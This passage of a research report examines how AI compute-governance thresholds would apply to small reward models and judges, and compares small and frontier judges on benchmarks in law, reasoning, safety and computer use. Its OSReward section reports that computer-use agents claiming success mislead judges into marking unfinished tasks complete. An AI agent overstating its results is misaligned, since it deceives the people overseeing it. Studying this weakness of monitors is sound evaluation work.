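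Because of that second concern, the draft also limits research, which could affect small judges more than the compute limits would. It restricts research into training methods for general-purpose systems that would significantly raise their capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute they need. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, is not restricted. A new way of training reward models could fall into either category. It might greatly improve the general-purpose generators that learn from those rewards, but a judge that only checks biomedical answers looks like a particular application. An international technical body would decide such cases, and could also exempt activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology from the compute limits.

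In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a much higher ceiling of $10^{27}$ FLOP for training, along with a limit of $10^{20}$ FLOP per second on running a model. To reach the second limit, an 8-billion-parameter judge would have to read about 6 billion tokens (words or word fragments) a second.

### Limits on loss and on shares of compute

OpenAI's leaders favour a limit on pretraining loss rather than FLOP. OpenAI reports that this loss, measured on the company's own code, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. A more recent model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He does not suggest a value for the first limit.

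A limit on loss would apply to base models. Training a base model to judge answers isn't meant to improve its prediction of general text, so its loss would probably change little. A reward model has no pretraining loss of its own because it no longer predicts words. The limit would affect small judges only if their base models came close to it, which is unlikely at 8 billion parameters if developers set the limit for frontier models.

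*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would instead limit how AI companies divide up their compute. Companies would log and classify every job on their chips, publish the share of compute each category uses, and have an independent auditor check the figures. They would then cap capabilities work at a fixed share. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In one illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises safeguard classifiers, which monitor for misuse, from 4% to 11%.

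They define capabilities compute as any compute that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Their examples include generating or filtering data and training more capable AIs. By that definition, a reward model that helps train a general-purpose generator would count as capabilities work, since its scores are meant to improve the generator. A safeguard classifier would not, because it has its own category.

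The same model could be both a safeguard classifier and a reward model. Suppose a company trains a small judge to recognize instructions for making weapons. The judge is a safeguard classifier if it blocks such answers before customers see them, but its category is less clear if the company uses its verdicts as rewards in training. Teaching a generator to refuse dangerous requests adds little capability, but many reward models also score helpfulness and correctness, and Larsen and Dean count mixed work as capabilities work. A judge that only tests finished models would probably count as safety work. Larsen and Dean acknowledge many edge cases, and they care less about the exact definition than about keeping work with large effects on capabilities out of the other categories.

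The 15% cap on shares would affect even the smallest reward model, because the compute used to train it would come out of the same allowance as experiments on frontier models. Teams training small judges would have to compete with frontier teams for that compute. A limit on single training runs, by contrast, would let a developer train as many small judges as it likes.

### How much compute a small judge takes

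The European Commission's guidelines give a simple formula for the training compute of a large language model:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A teacher that only labels answers doesn't have its parameters adjusted, so its compute is about $2 \times P \times D$. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these $P$ counts only the active parameters.

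The 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model is a demanding example, because its 26 million pairs are far more than most small judges learn from. Assume that training goes through the data once and that each answer, together with its question, has 1,000 tokens. The 52 million answers then contain $5.2 \times 10^{10}$ tokens, and training takes

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.2 \times 10^{10}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP.}$$

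Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips need about a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations. At that speed, the same chips could train this reward model in about two days. MIRI estimates that a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP costs around a million dollars. At that rate, the reward model would cost about $2,500 to train.

The next table compares this with other kinds of training and with the compute for teachers and base models. The training lengths are assumptions, except where a developer has published a token count.

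| Computation | Assumptions | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter judge on 10,000 teacher verdicts | 3,000 tokens each | $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Reinforcement learning for a 7-billion-parameter judge on 10,000 pairs | 32 attempts per pair, 3,000 tokens each | $5.4 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Training Atla's 8-billion-parameter judge | 16 hours on eight H100 chips at half their peak speed | $2.3 \times 10^{20}$ |
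| Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 26 million pairs | 1,000 tokens per answer | $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Labelling 26 million pairs once | 37 billion active parameters, 3,000 tokens per label | $5.8 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Labelling 26 million pairs ten times | 37 billion active parameters, 10,000 tokens per label | $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Pretraining Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion tokens | $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ |
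| Pretraining Qwen3-8B | 36 trillion tokens | $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ |

Labelling can take more compute than the training it supports. DeepSeek-V3, one of Skywork's teachers, has 37 billion active parameters. Skywork's total labelling compute is uncertain because the team asked large models about only part of the pool, but queried each model several times.

Pretraining the base model takes far more compute than either. The amount also varies widely between models of the same size, since Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on more than twice as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B. Training the reward model adds about 0.15% to Qwen3-8B's total, while the Commission accepts estimates that are off by as much as 30%.

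The table below compares the reward model and a newly trained equivalent of Qwen3-8B with each threshold. A dash means that the rule applies only to modifications of an existing model.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold in FLOP | What happens above it | Reward model's own training, relative to threshold | New base model, relative to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, smaller runs | $10^{22}$ | Approval needed | 25% | 170 times |
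| EU, modifying a model of unknown compute | $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ | Duties | 7.5% | – |
| MIRI draft, post-training | $10^{23}$ | Ban | 2.5% | – |
| EU, modifying Qwen3-8B | $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ | Duties | 0.4% | – |
| MIRI draft, new models | $10^{24}$ | Ban | 0.25% | 1.7 times |
| EU, systemic risk | $10^{25}$ | Duties | 0.025% | 17% |
| California and New York | $10^{26}$ | Duties | 0.0025% | 1.7% |
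| Aguirre | $10^{27}$ | Ban | 0.00025% | 0.17% |

None of these thresholds would prohibit training the reward model or require permission for it. Training a 30-billion-parameter version on the same data would take about $9.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, still just below MIRI's threshold for requiring approval.

MIRI's draft would prohibit training a new base model like Qwen3-8B. That model has only 8 billion parameters, but Alibaba trained it on so much text that its training compute exceeds the draft's limit. The draft would allow a new base model like Llama 3.1 8B, subject to approval. Both models fall far below thresholds of $10^{25}$ FLOP or higher.

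### Whether to count the teacher

Pretraining used to account for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, and pretraining compute was a reasonable proxy for capability, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now get much of a model's capability from distillation, synthetic data, reward models and training in step-by-step reasoning. A small student can therefore be more capable than its own training compute suggests, so several researchers want the teacher's compute to count as well.

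Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that a developer should count everything it spends on the way to a finished system, because otherwise the system can look much cheaper than it was. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, from which V3 had partly learned. They cited the European Commission's draft guidelines in support of counting teacher models such as R1. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission changed its position on several points before publishing the final guidelines on 18 July 2025. The final guidelines exempt teacher models.

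Aguirre's accounting is the broadest. It covers every computation whose result could have affected the model's output. For a student model, that would include the teacher's training, the training of any model that taught the teacher, and so on. The tracing stops where a person has made a significant change to the input.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, recommends a much narrower count in its *Issue Brief*. Developers would count separately trained models separately, even when they work together in one product, so a chatbot and its safety filter would each have their own total. Developers would also leave out versions they had discarded. Casper and colleagues object that this would allow a developer to omit a teacher model's training altogether.

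To see the effect of these choices, suppose a developer trains a reward model from Qwen3-8B on 26 million pairs that DeepSeek-V3 has labelled once each. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. None of these rules was written for small judges, so the totals involve some interpretation.

| Accounting | What counts for this judge | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
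| MIRI draft | Its own training | $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Casper and colleagues | Its own training and the labelling, since the base model and teacher are open | $8.3 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its own training and the base model | $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ |
| European Commission | Its own training, the base model and the labelling, if the labels are private | $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Aguirre | All of these and the teacher's training | At least $4.7 \times 10^{24}$ |

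The largest total is almost 1,900 times the smallest. If MIRI's ban on runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP used Aguirre's accounting, it would cover this judge. Under Aguirre's own ceiling of $10^{27}$ FLOP, the broad accounting would make little difference, since even a judge with five teachers that each took $10^{26}$ FLOP to train would reach only about half the limit. How regulators count the teachers' compute therefore matters most when the cap is low.

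Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given capability by up to a factor of ten, and they suggest two ways to deal with this. Regulators could apply the duties to any student model whose teacher exceeds the threshold, or they could set a threshold ten times lower for distilled models, which would be $10^{24}$ FLOP in the EU.

Neither approach fits small judges well. The first would place the same duties on a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters as on its frontier teacher. The second would cover a judge based on Qwen3-8B but not one based on Llama 3.1 8B, even if the two performed equally well.

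Pistillo and Villalobos also recommend counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose this figure because about 14.4% more compute lowers a model's loss by 2%, roughly the smallest improvement researchers can reliably detect. The Skywork reward model's training is about a hundredth of that limit when the base is Qwen3-8B. The same distilled judge that could face a regulator's full attention under their other recommendation would therefore be too small a modification to count under this one.

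The best argument for counting a teacher's compute is that a student may acquire abilities it could not have developed with its own compute. This argument applies to a student that copies a teacher's answers on every subject, but it is much weaker for a reward model. A label that picks one of two answers contains at most one bit of information, so 26 million labels contain at most about 3 megabytes. Written verdicts convey more, but they still cover only one task.

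Counting a teacher's training compute in full also means counting it again for every student. If a company used one large model to train a hundred small judges, each judge's total would include all the compute used to train the large model. The makers of a judge often can't know this total, because many companies don't publish how much compute they used to train their models. Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates in such cases.

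Compute totals also leave out human work. By the earlier estimate, human verdicts for the Skywork models would have cost at least four times as much as the final training run. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute because human data can be expensive without using any compute.

None of these methods measures how much an evaluator improves the generators trained against it. Regulators who want to slow capability gains would have to look at how developers use an evaluator, as Larsen and Dean try to do in their classification.

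### Exempting open models and safety work

Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute behind models and data that are already free for anyone to use. Records of how these were made are often inconsistent, so a full count may be impossible. An open model is also available to everyone whether or not a particular developer counts it. But they suggest that a developer should still count a resource that it released itself shortly before the project began, for example within the previous six months.

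This exemption would cover much of what makers of small judges use, including open base models, open teachers and public collections of ranked answers. It would not fully cover closed teachers, because a developer that pays to query one would have to count at least the compute spent on those queries. Two judges of equal size and accuracy could therefore have different compute totals if one learned from an open teacher and the other from a closed one.

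Casper and colleagues also want to exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that developers have no reason to cut back on it to stay below a threshold. Their examples include removing child abuse material from training data, teaching models to refuse criminal requests, and testing for threats to national security. The exemption would not cover work that also makes the model more capable, and the developer would have to justify each exemption in a report that auditors can check.

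A judge that only tests models for dangerous behaviour should qualify, but a reward model that scores both safety and helpfulness should not. Some cases would be hard to classify even with honest reporting, because a judge that detects false statements can make a generator both safer and more useful.

The safety exemption would rarely matter for small judges under a limit on single training runs, because their training compute is far below the thresholds. It could matter for much larger evaluators. Training one with 500 billion active parameters on the same 26 million pairs would take about $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is above the threshold for MIRI's ban on post-training. A developer that wanted to build such a model to monitor other AIs would need an exception from the treaty's technical body.

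## How small judges score against frontier judges

By mid-2025, the best small reward models matched or beat much larger general models on most preference benchmarks. On newer tests in law and computer use, the frontier judges of 2026 score higher than small ones, by margins that vary widely by task.

### What the main benchmarks test

To see how the benchmarks differ, suppose the question is how many minutes are in a week. One answer gives a one-line calculation and the right result, 10,080. The other has headings, bold type and a friendly explanation, but ends with the wrong result, 10,800.

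Liu and colleagues explain in their survey of the tests that RewardBench's 2,985 pairs come from 23 sources and cover ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

RM-Bench measures how easily style misleads an evaluator. The two answers in each pair differ little in content, sometimes by a single wrong word, and the benchmark varies their presentation separately. In easy pairs the right answer looks better, in normal pairs both answers have the same style, and in hard pairs the wrong answer looks better.

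JudgeBench tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer to a difficult question. Its 350 pairs of answers cover specialist knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. A judge usually has to work out the solution to know which answer is right.

PPE has two parts. PPE Preference contains 16,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The label is the visitor's choice, so a polished answer with a wrong number could count as the better one. PPE Correctness uses questions with checkable solutions and has 32 answers to each, so it can also test whether an evaluator can find a good answer among many.

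In most of RewardBench 2, a test from 2025, the model has to pick the best of four answers. The test covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and "focus", which means answering the question the user asked. A sixth category, "ties", contains questions with several correct answers. Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

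Liu and colleagues also used a seventh test, RMB, which covers 49 kinds of everyday task. GPT-4 rated its answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, and people checked the results.

### Why RewardBench scores stopped tracking the others

Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and on the newer benchmarks. Overall, models with higher RewardBench scores tended to do better on the newer benchmarks too. But as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to more than 90%, results on the others could improve, fall or stay the same.

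In their results, RewardBench scores had become a weak guide to scores on the other six benchmarks. The large reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 95.1% on RewardBench but averaged 70.2% on the other six, and QRM-Gemma-2-27B, also a large reward model, scored 94.4% but averaged 60.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 84.2% on RewardBench but averaged 68.5% on the rest.

One likely reason is that 16 of the 20 best models on RewardBench had the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. Liu and colleagues conclude that open reward models had made little progress since September 2024. Among those built on Google's Gemma 2 27B, every variant with a modified training loss had a lower average score than the original.

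The models may also have learned shortcuts. RewardBench, which built its pairs partly by automatic methods, acknowledges that the correct answers in its reasoning section may share superficial features. RM-Bench offers some evidence that style was one such shortcut. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 94.3% on RewardBench but only 42.1% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer is better presented and guessing would score 50%.

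The study does not measure how much each of these causes contributed. But a RewardBench score above 90% is weak evidence that an evaluator will do well at anything else. RewardBench 2 and PPE scores are more useful because they correlate better with the quality of the answers developers get when they use the evaluator for training or best-of-N sampling.

### Small reward models against the frontier of 2024 and 2025

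The Skywork-Reward-V2 models came out in July 2025. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9% across all seven benchmarks, about the same as GPT-4o (70.4%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (70.8%). The version built on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3%, and the one built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.8%.

By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which dated from the first half of 2024. The average also obscures large differences between benchmarks. The 0.6-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o by 7.8 points on JudgeBench but trailed it by 3.6 on RewardBench 2, where it scored just 34.0% on ties.

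The next table covers the three benchmarks with the most comparable scores. The Qwen rows without "Skywork" in the name are general models prompted to judge. A dash means no comparable score.

| Model | Parameters | Released | RewardBench 2 (%) | JudgeBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | May 2024 | 64.9 | 59.8 | 73.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Undisclosed | June 2024 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |
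| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 70 billion | 2024 | 76.5 | 70.2 | 75.4 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Undisclosed | January 2025 | – | 86.2 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash preview | Undisclosed | April 2025 | 77.2 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | Undisclosed | May 2025 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | July 2025 | 61.3 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | July 2025 | 78.2 | 73.4 | 82.6 |
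| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | July 2025 | 84.1 | 80.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | July 2025 | 76.1 | 77.5 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | February 2026 | 65.5 | 79.1 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 2026 | 76.5 | 84.0 | 83.3 |

Whether small judges match the frontier models of mid-2025 depends on the test. Both 8-billion-parameter Skywork models scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on RewardBench 2. On JudgeBench, however, OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, beat the better of the two by 6.2 points.

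Published scores for 2026 frontier models on these general tests are hard to find. GPT-5.4 reached 83.6% on RewardBench 2 with added criteria and repeated scoring, about the same as the Llama-based Skywork model.

The general benchmarks probably favour specialized models somewhat. Liu and colleagues removed every training pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark question, and stricter checks later found no remaining overlap. But their 26 million pairs still cover the same kinds of chat, coding and mathematics questions as the benchmarks, while the frontier models were given only a prompt.

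### A 27-billion-parameter judge against one with 235 billion

Apertus is a family of fully open language models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre. To train version 1.5, its developers needed a judge that could score new answers throughout the run. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, compared three of Alibaba's general-purpose models as candidates, prompting each to rate answers for helpfulness.

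Qwen3.6-27B scored 76.5% on RewardBench 2, about the same as Qwen3-235B's 76.1%, and 84.0% on JudgeBench, where Qwen3-235B scored 77.5%. The developers chose the smaller model, which fits on one node of their supercomputer, while the larger one needs four.

Qwen3.6-27B's advantage over Qwen3-235B is smaller than their parameter counts suggest. Qwen3-235B uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, while Qwen3.6-27B uses all 27 billion. The smaller model therefore needs far less memory but slightly more computation per token. JudgeBench is also small enough that chance alone can move a score by about 4 points in either direction.

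The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, Qwen3-235B scored 67.9% when asked to rate helpfulness and 80.4% when asked to rate truthfulness. Qwen3.6-27B scored 80.9% when asked to rate helpfulness. A comparison that uses a single prompt can therefore show a large gap between two models that a different prompt would mostly remove.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses 3 billion parameters per token, did worst on RewardBench 2 at 65.5%. Most of the deficit came from ties, where it scored 44.0%, compared with 87.1% for the 27-billion-parameter model. On JudgeBench it scored slightly higher than Qwen3-235B.

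The comparison includes no frontier judge, since Qwen3-235B was a strong open model of mid-2025. But it shows that within about a year, a general 27-billion-parameter model could do the judging that had required a 235-billion-parameter one, without special training for the task.

### Checking answers against a known solution

Small models do better still when they can see the correct solution. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, none of them trained as judges. Each model saw a question, the reference solution and another model's answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. The questions came from eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning, and each model gave 64,824 verdicts per setting.

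Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, was right 89.6% of the time. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion, reached 88.2%, and Qwen3-4B reached 87.8%. Accuracy dropped sharply only among the smallest models, to 76.4% for Qwen3-0.6B and 65.5% for Llama 3.2 1B, each at its better setting.

These figures are not comparable with scores on preference benchmarks, because a judge that has the solution only needs to check whether the answer matches it. They are also higher because most of the answers were correct. One of the two models that wrote the answers solved 95% of the problems in GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, and the other solved 82%, so a judge that approved every answer would have been right about 89% of the time.

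Accuracy also varied widely by subject. The best judges scored 92% to 97% on mathematics but 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations. With short verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.9% on mathematics and 58.7% on general reasoning.

Laddha and colleagues conclude that reliable automatic evaluation does not require large proprietary models, but they tested none of those models. Their closest test compared the small judges' ratings of 80 conversations with those of two open models with 120 and 397 billion parameters. The highest rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Phi-4, the best at checking answers, had a correlation of only 0.21. Agreement with human ratings of summaries was also moderate, at 0.52 for the best judge.

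### Safety and chat

The best small reward models do especially well on safety and ordinary chat. The table below gives RewardBench 2 scores by category from Liu et al. and Xu, Turki et al.

| Category | Claude Opus 4 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | Skywork, Qwen3-8B (%) | Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen3.6-27B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 89.5 | 90.9 | 94.0 | 96.7 | 91.8 |
| Focus | 86.2 | 86.7 | 96.4 | 98.4 | 81.4 |
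| Factual accuracy | 82.7 | 65.7 | 79.8 | 84.6 | 77.9 |
| Mathematics | 74.9 | 81.1 | 77.0 | 77.6 | 75.4 |
| Precise instructions | 41.9 | 55.3 | 49.1 | 66.2 | 45.6 |
| Ties | 83.7 | 83.4 | 72.9 | 81.2 | 87.1 |

The Skywork models have their largest and most consistent lead in focus, where they score about 10 points or more above both frontier models. Training on preferences could plausibly help here, because the evaluator has to recognise which answer addresses the question rather than solve a problem or recall an obscure fact, and the training data contain millions of examples.

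Small and frontier models both score lower on agreement with people's actual choices. On PPE Preference, GPT-4o scored 67.7% and the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models scored 70.6% and 77.3%. The choices in this benchmark come from visitors to Chatbot Arena, who disagree with one another, so no evaluator could get close to 100%.

### Factual knowledge and law

Small judges show little sign of weakness in factual knowledge on the general benchmarks, even though small models can store fewer facts than large ones. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, the Llama-based Skywork model scored 76.6% and Qwen3.6-27B scored 80.5%, compared with 66.2% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 67.5% for o3-mini at high effort.

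The results are different in law. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions in Chinese, covering tasks from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. About 30 models wrote the answers. Fixed rules or a proprietary model scored them against criteria from legal annotators, and the team kept only the pairs on which a human reviewer agreed with the automatic preference.

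| Model | All tasks (%) | Legal knowledge (%) | Legal analysis (%) | Legal writing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 87.0 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.7 | 93.0 | 88.1 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81.5 | 88.4 | 84.1 | 80.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 78.1 | 77.1 | 84.1 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 75.7 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 73.5 | 79.2 | 68.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 | 63.7 |

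The Qwen-based Skywork model trails Claude Opus 4.7 by 8.7 points overall. The gap is 14.7 points on legal knowledge but only 2.9 on analysis, which involves reasoning about facts and evidence given in the question. On tasks that require a decision, such as predicting a criminal sentence, the Skywork model scored 79.7%, compared with 73.0% for GPT-5.5.

A further experiment suggests that missing knowledge explains much of the gap. When Huang and colleagues included the reference answer in the prompt, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3's score rose from 77.8% to 86.1%, almost equal to Claude Opus 4.7's score without the reference. On legal knowledge alone, the gap between Qwen3 and Claude shrank from about 15 points to 4. A developer who already has good reference answers may therefore need a frontier judge much less.

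The labels limit how precisely this test can rank the best models. In a check on 5% of the pairs, independent annotators agreed with one another only about 80% of the time. Using a proprietary model to score many of the answers may also have biased the test towards pairs that suit frontier judges, although human review should have reduced that effect.

### Hard reasoning

On JudgeBench's logic questions, o3-mini at high effort scored 89.8%, while the Llama-based Skywork model and Qwen3.6-27B both scored 75.5%. o3-mini also judged every programming pair correctly, compared with 78.6% for the Skywork model and 90.5% for Qwen3.6-27B. The programming set has only 42 pairs, so one verdict changes a score by 2.4 points. In mathematics, both small judges scored 89.3%, slightly more than o3-mini's 87.5%.

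Unlike o3-mini, a reward model cannot work through a logic puzzle in steps, which probably explains part of the difference. Mathematics may be less affected because errors often show up in the written solution, where a reward model can sometimes spot them without solving the problem again.

Small judges' accuracy can also vary widely within one kind of reasoning. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests evaluators on formal mathematical proofs with deliberately introduced errors. Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter judge, scored 94% when the error involved inserted Python code but 20% when a misleading explanation in ordinary language accompanied a faulty proof. Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from 52% to 78% across the five kinds of error. Testing the small judge only on the Python errors would therefore have greatly overstated its ability.

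### Precise instructions

Evaluators of every size have difficulty judging whether a response follows an instruction such as "do not use the letter u". On this part of RewardBench 2, where guessing yields 25%, Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9% and Qwen3-235B scored 43.1%. Before Skywork-Reward-V2, no conventional reward model in Liu and colleagues' comparison had reached 50%. Their Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 66.2%, higher than any proprietary model they compared, but it picked the wrong answer about a third of the time.

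The weakness matters most for instructions that a short program can't check, such as "explain this without assuming any knowledge of chemistry".

### Judging what agents did

An AI agent that operates a computer leaves a record of screenshots, actions and stated reasoning, and a judge uses this record to decide whether the agent completed its task. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,019 such records from the web, Android, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labelled each record, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. A subset called OSReward-Hard contains 284 difficult cases, most of which the annotators had disagreed on.

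Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 89.7% of the full set and GPT-5.5 on 89.5%. OS-Shepherd-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model that the team trained for this task, reached 86.1%.

About 70% of the hard cases are failures, so a judge that always answered "fail" would score about 70%, slightly more than Claude. That judge would score only 50% on balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on successes with accuracy on failures. By this measure, Claude scored 69.7% on the hard cases and OS-Shepherd-9B scored 61.9%, a gap about twice as wide as on the full set.

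Every judge that Sun and colleagues tested erred mainly by marking unfinished tasks as complete. These mistakes made up about two thirds of all errors. The judges relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so an agent that claimed success could mislead them. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered the judges' performance by an average of 7.2 points, whereas changing which screenshots they saw changed it by less than half a point.

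Training greatly reduced this leniency in the small judge. OS-Shepherd-9B caught 57.6% of the failures among the hard cases, while its base model, Qwen3.5-9B, caught 14.1%. The trained model also accepted fewer real successes, 66.3% compared with the base model's 97.7%.

For many developers, the difference in price will matter more than the difference in accuracy. The team estimates that a modest reinforcement-learning run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. The small judge's training also carried over to three computer-use benchmarks built by other researchers, where the judge agreed with the official checks more often than any general open model, including one with 397 billion parameters.

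### Special training or a better base model

Both newer base models and judge training contribute to small judges' gains. The distinction matters because a compute cap could hold back new base models without affecting judge training. Judge training seems to help most when its examples resemble the test.

The next table shows small models before and after training as evaluators. The OSReward rows use balanced accuracy.

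| Test | Base model | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Frontier judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalRewardBench | Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 78.1 | 86.9 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| LegalRewardBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4 | 70.9 | 86.9 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| OSReward, full set | Qwen3.5-9B | 79.4 | 86.3 | 90.0 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OSReward-Hard | Qwen3.5-9B | 55.9 | 61.9 | 69.7 (Claude Opus 4.8) |

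Sun and colleagues' training closed about two thirds of the gap to the frontier judge on the full OSReward set and a little over 40% on the hard cases. In law, Skywork's general training closed only about a fifth of the gap for Qwen3-8B. The difference makes sense because Sun and colleagues trained their model on nearly 100,000 judgements of computer-use records, using labels that several strong models had agreed on. Skywork's data were mostly general questions, and over 95% of the pairs were in English.

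However, training on purpose-made data does not guarantee a large gain. Huang and colleagues also trained reward models on legal preferences and found limited and inconsistent improvements.

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *FairJudge*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 16,000 judging examples, including pairs that taught it to ignore the order and length of answers. Its agreement with human labels on an existing test rose from 69.6% to 76.8%, compared with 72.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger but older general model. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 69.3% and the 2-billion-parameter version 71.5%, so larger models did not always score higher, even within one family.

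The amount and quality of training data can greatly change how well a judge built on the same base model scores. Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, trained Qwen3-8B as a reward model on about 40,000 human-labelled pairs, and it scored 67.3% on RM-Bench. A more elaborate way of turning the model's internal activity into a score raised this to 71.1%. Skywork trained a reward model from Qwen3-8B on 26 million pairs, and it scored 82.6%. The two teams also used different training methods, so the data may not account for the whole 15-point difference.

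The same experiments show how much the base model matters. With identical data and an ordinary scoring layer, Miao and colleagues got 58.0% from Phi-3.5-mini, a 2024 model with 3.8 billion parameters, and 67.6% from Qwen3-4B, a newer model of about the same size. With so little training data, moving up to Qwen3-8B brought no further gain.

The best base model depends on the task. Skywork's Llama-based reward model beat its Qwen-based one by 6.5 points on the general benchmarks but lost by 7.3 on the Chinese law test, although both were trained on the same 26 million preference pairs. The Qwen model led by 8.3 points on the law test before judge training, and training on general preferences hardly changed that lead.

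## Spending more compute when judging

Developers can make a trained evaluator more accurate by spending more inference-time compute on each verdict. They can have it reason in writing before it decides, run it several times and combine the results, or add the verdicts of other models. They can also tell it more precisely what to look for, which takes almost no extra compute. These methods don't change the model's parameters, so they need no training run.

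### Reasoning before the verdict

Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a setting that turns written reasoning on or off, which makes its effect easy to measure. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran versions with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters in both modes on RewardBench, presenting every pair in both orders. Reasoning raised average accuracy by about 10 points at each size. The researchers also tried several other aids with reasoning off. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model, and its last column counts only the judge's own FLOP.

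| Method | Average (%) | Harder chat (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning tasks (%) | Compute per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 79.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1.0 |
| Written reasoning | 89.7 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.8 |
| Three plain verdicts, combined | 80.0 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 3.0 |
| Scoring guide | 84.0 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.4 |
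| Seven worked examples | 83.6 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 8.2 |

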